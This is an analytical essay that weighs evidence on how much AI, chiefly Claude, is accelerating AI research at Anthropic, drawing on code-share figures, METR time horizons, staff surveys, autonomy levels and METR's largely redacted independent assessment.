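### What Anthropic counted

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company launched its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic gets the figure by tracing merged lines back to Claude. It probably understates Claude's share of lines, because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include files that other software generated automatically.

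The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of the new total, the other 20 per cent would still be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude's work are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than they used to, so much of that remainder is probably generated files or code that Anthropic failed to trace to Claude. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

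The most striking figure comes from a test in which Anthropic gives every new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

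Every model gets the same task, so the test is good evidence that the models have improved at it. But Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Engineers have presumably spent years tuning the code that trains Claude, so a model with the same skill might improve it much less.

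Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because software developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues, who used a fourfold gain in their estimate of the feedback, also thought it too high. In May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also said Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

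### Why more automated work need not mean faster progress

The share of work that is automated can rise without any acceleration. Suppose a team writes 100 lines of code a day by hand, then starts using an AI system, which adds 400 lines a day of small tools and tidying-up that nobody would have bothered with before. The AI system's share of the code rises from zero to 80 per cent and the team's total output rises fivefold, but its main project advances no faster.

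In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Favaro and Clark give them as an example of work that people would otherwise have left undone, so the fixes did not bring the next model four years closer. Outside the company, GitHub, the site where most of the world's programmers keep their code, recorded about a billion saved changes in 2025 and by the middle of 2026 was on course for 14 billion in a year. This increase does not show that software is improving fourteen times as fast.

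Even when AI takes over work that matters, the remaining work limits the gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Thorstad used the same arithmetic to argue against self-improving machines. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Human review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code, and employees now have far more ideas and half-built tools than the company can pursue.

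Favaro and Clark argue that AI would bring "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well, because people would spend their time on choosing, a small fraction of the work, and each person would direct far more of the rest. But this argument supports only a single jump in speed, which doesn't compound. Suppose that choosing is 5 per cent of the work and Claude does the other 95 per cent instantly. Research then goes twenty times faster, which would be extraordinary, but it stays at that speed until somebody finds a way to choose faster too.

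The account of AI progress in *When AI Builds Itself* also helps sceptics more than Anthropic notices. The paper says that large-scale progress is mostly a matter of tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments researchers can run and how quickly. If so, the scarce resource is computing power for experiments, and adding many artificial researchers will help only as far as thinking can replace computing power. Economists have not yet been able to measure how far it can.

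Eight times as much code may still mean much more research. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree. To see how such a result could come about, suppose that code counts for a third of research, so that multiplying the amount of code by c while everything else stays the same multiplies output by c^(1/3). Eight times as much code then doubles output. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If half the lines are padding, c is only 4 and output rises by a factor of 1.6.

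### How long a task can a machine do?

Favaro and Clark's first evidence from outside the company is METR's time horizons. METR finds out how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then works out the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 12 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

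Favaro and Clark report that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 managed tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours. They say that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four, and that if this continues, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. Their arithmetic is right, since doubling every four months from 12 hours in early 2026 gives two working weeks around the start of 2027.

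The three points give less support to the claim that progress is speeding up. Going from four minutes to an hour and a half took about four and a half doublings in a year, or one every 2.7 months, whereas going from there to 12 hours took three doublings, or one every four months. Three models are far too few to establish a trend, and METR's full series does show faster growth since 2024 than before. But an explosion requires the doubling time to keep falling, and a fall from seven months to four could also occur if developers found a better way of training models and then continued at a new steady pace.

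METR can't settle this with its present tasks, because few of them are long enough. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what it could measure, and it warns that estimates beyond that length are unreliable. Readers therefore can't tell whether the curve bends up or down after that point. The other public tests that Favaro and Clark cite have the same problem, because a test can't measure how fast models are improving once every new model gets full marks. On SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix bugs in real programs, scores went from the low single digits to nearly full marks in two years. On CORE-Bench, in which it has to reproduce the results of published papers, they went from about 20 per cent to nearly full marks in fifteen months.

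Others have extended the curve further. In September 2026, more than twenty researchers, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark, and the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a joint paper. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. Anthropic's doubling time gives a similar date. Going from 12 hours to six months of a person's work takes about six and a half more doublings, which would take until the spring of 2028. However, the agreement adds little support if both forecasts extend much the same trend. METR also has to use tasks that it can score, and six-month research projects seldom have known answers to score against.

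### Experiments with a score and research without one

Favaro and Clark agree that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at reaching them. Their best evidence that the gap is closing is an experiment from April 2026, in which Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. If the weak model supervises badly, the strong model does little better than its supervisor. The strong model does much better when it learns from correct answers, and researchers can measure how much of the difference a method recovers. Two people recovered about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They thought of the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings.

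The result is impressive, although two people working normal hours would have put in only about 80 hours. People also chose the problem and the scoring method, so the agents always had a measure of their progress. The method they found did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Kirgis and colleagues set agents a harder task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave the agents research questions from papers that had not yet appeared, so the agents could not have read the answers, and asked the papers' original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected the research in both cases. Two cases are not many, but they fit Anthropic's own description, in which Claude needs little help to run an experiment and a lot of help to decide which one is worth running. They also suggest that the 97 per cent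 result depended heavily on the task having a score.

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement directly. Its researchers found 129 moments in real working sessions with Claude when a person had taken a wrong turn. They showed various models only the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the person or the tested model had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

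Chance alone could shift each of those figures by about eight points, and the comparison favoured the models because the researchers had picked moments when the person had gone wrong. In a footnote, Anthropic reports that in 127 moments when the person's next step was already good, the judge preferred the models only about 20 per cent of the time. At these rates, a model that replaced the researcher at every step would do better more often than worse only if roughly two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were mistakes. The improvement from one model to the next is evidence for the fifth step of the argument, but in April 2026 the models were still far from good enough to replace the researcher at every step.

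### From 26 per cent to a factor of two

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more systematic count. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three kinds of figure that the company thinks the public needs: how much of AI research AI does, how well people oversee it, and where the computing power goes. Anthropic measures the first on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use with no person involved. At AL3 an AI system does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that AI "leads", it does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

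By this count, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, rightly put the verb in quotation marks, because a person still gives the instruction and checks the outcome.

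Anthropic based the count on internal messages and other documents, which it used its own models to rate. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of any standard method. If a model applied "most of a task" a little too loosely, a lot of work could be rated AL4 instead of AL3. That error is less likely to account for the whole rise from under 1 per cent, provided the company used the same rater throughout.

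If the 26 per cent is exactly right, and that work now takes people no time while the rest takes as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require people to do the other 74 per cent about one and a half times as fast, which is plausible if Claude helps with nearly all of it. The index alone can't show whether they work that much faster.

In the same month, Anthropic published an estimate of the effect on progress in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document that accompanies the model. The company found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card does not contradict the index. The share of the work that Claude led grew more than 26-fold in six months, but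 the remaining human work and the supply of computing power may have prevented a sustained doubling of the company's pace.

In August, according to Mint, about 30,000 agents were at work at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They are not equal to 30,000 researchers, and many were doing work that nobody would have paid a person to do. But if labour were all that Anthropic lacked, that many agents should have far more than doubled the pace.

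Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, put the sceptical case in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", which also came out that September. On his reading, OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on the company's own real research tasks, however well they did elsewhere. Results on such tasks are good evidence to ask for, because they come closer to measuring research than counts of lines of code do. Their weakness is that outsiders mostly see released models, and by the autumn Anthropic was using several that it had not released.

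### METR's investigation

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied Anthropic's data on training, computing power and those unreleased models, and interviewed the people who built them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November and is the most thorough outside check any AI company has allowed on this question.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was the models' scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the estimate that these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.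 Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the range at 1.3 to 3 in its overall judgement, which allowed for more kinds of error.

METR was confident that higher spending did not explain the acceleration, because the computing power used for training had not been growing any faster than before. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it considered that number very uncertain. Most of AI's contribution came through researchers using it as an assistant, not from AI systems working alone.

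This is compatible with the finding in the Opus 5.5 system card, because progress can be twice as fast as before without AI having doubled it. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI. AI then multiplied that pace by about 1.7.

METR's result also makes it possible to compare the measures that Anthropic and its staff have used:

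| What someone measured | Gain |
|---|---|
| Speed of the training code in Anthropic's test, from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview | about 17 times |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity, October 2026 | about 12 times |
| Code merged per engineer, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 times |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity, March 2026 | about 4 times |
| Pace of improvement in the models, before and after October 2025 | 1.9 times |

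The gains are smaller on measures closer to progress in the models themselves. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. METR considered it very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because a researcher who works faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The 1.9 figure may be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI companies are best at improving performance on such tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The result also depends on the scale used, as it did for Chalmers. METR thought the figure could also be too low as a guide to the future if AI took over more of the research.

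Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the public still can't examine the conclusion. METR takes no payment for its work, though KSL reports that the companies it evaluates give it free use of their models.

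METR did use its access to correct the company. Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a factor above two also seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the company's figures, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In this case at least, the company published a cautious number despite its interest in impressive ones. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

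The size of the acceleration surprised some close observers. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. He adds that the public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump at the time of Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

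They make it less likely, but METR's headline figure still compares only two periods, before and after October 2025. A single lasting switch from one steady pace to another would produce the same 1.9, and so would the start of an explosion, in which the pace keeps rising as each model helps to build the next. METR saw no sign of a shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress within the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. If Anthropic's models improve faster in 2027 than in 2026, again without faster growth in computing power, a single switch will be a much less plausible explanation.
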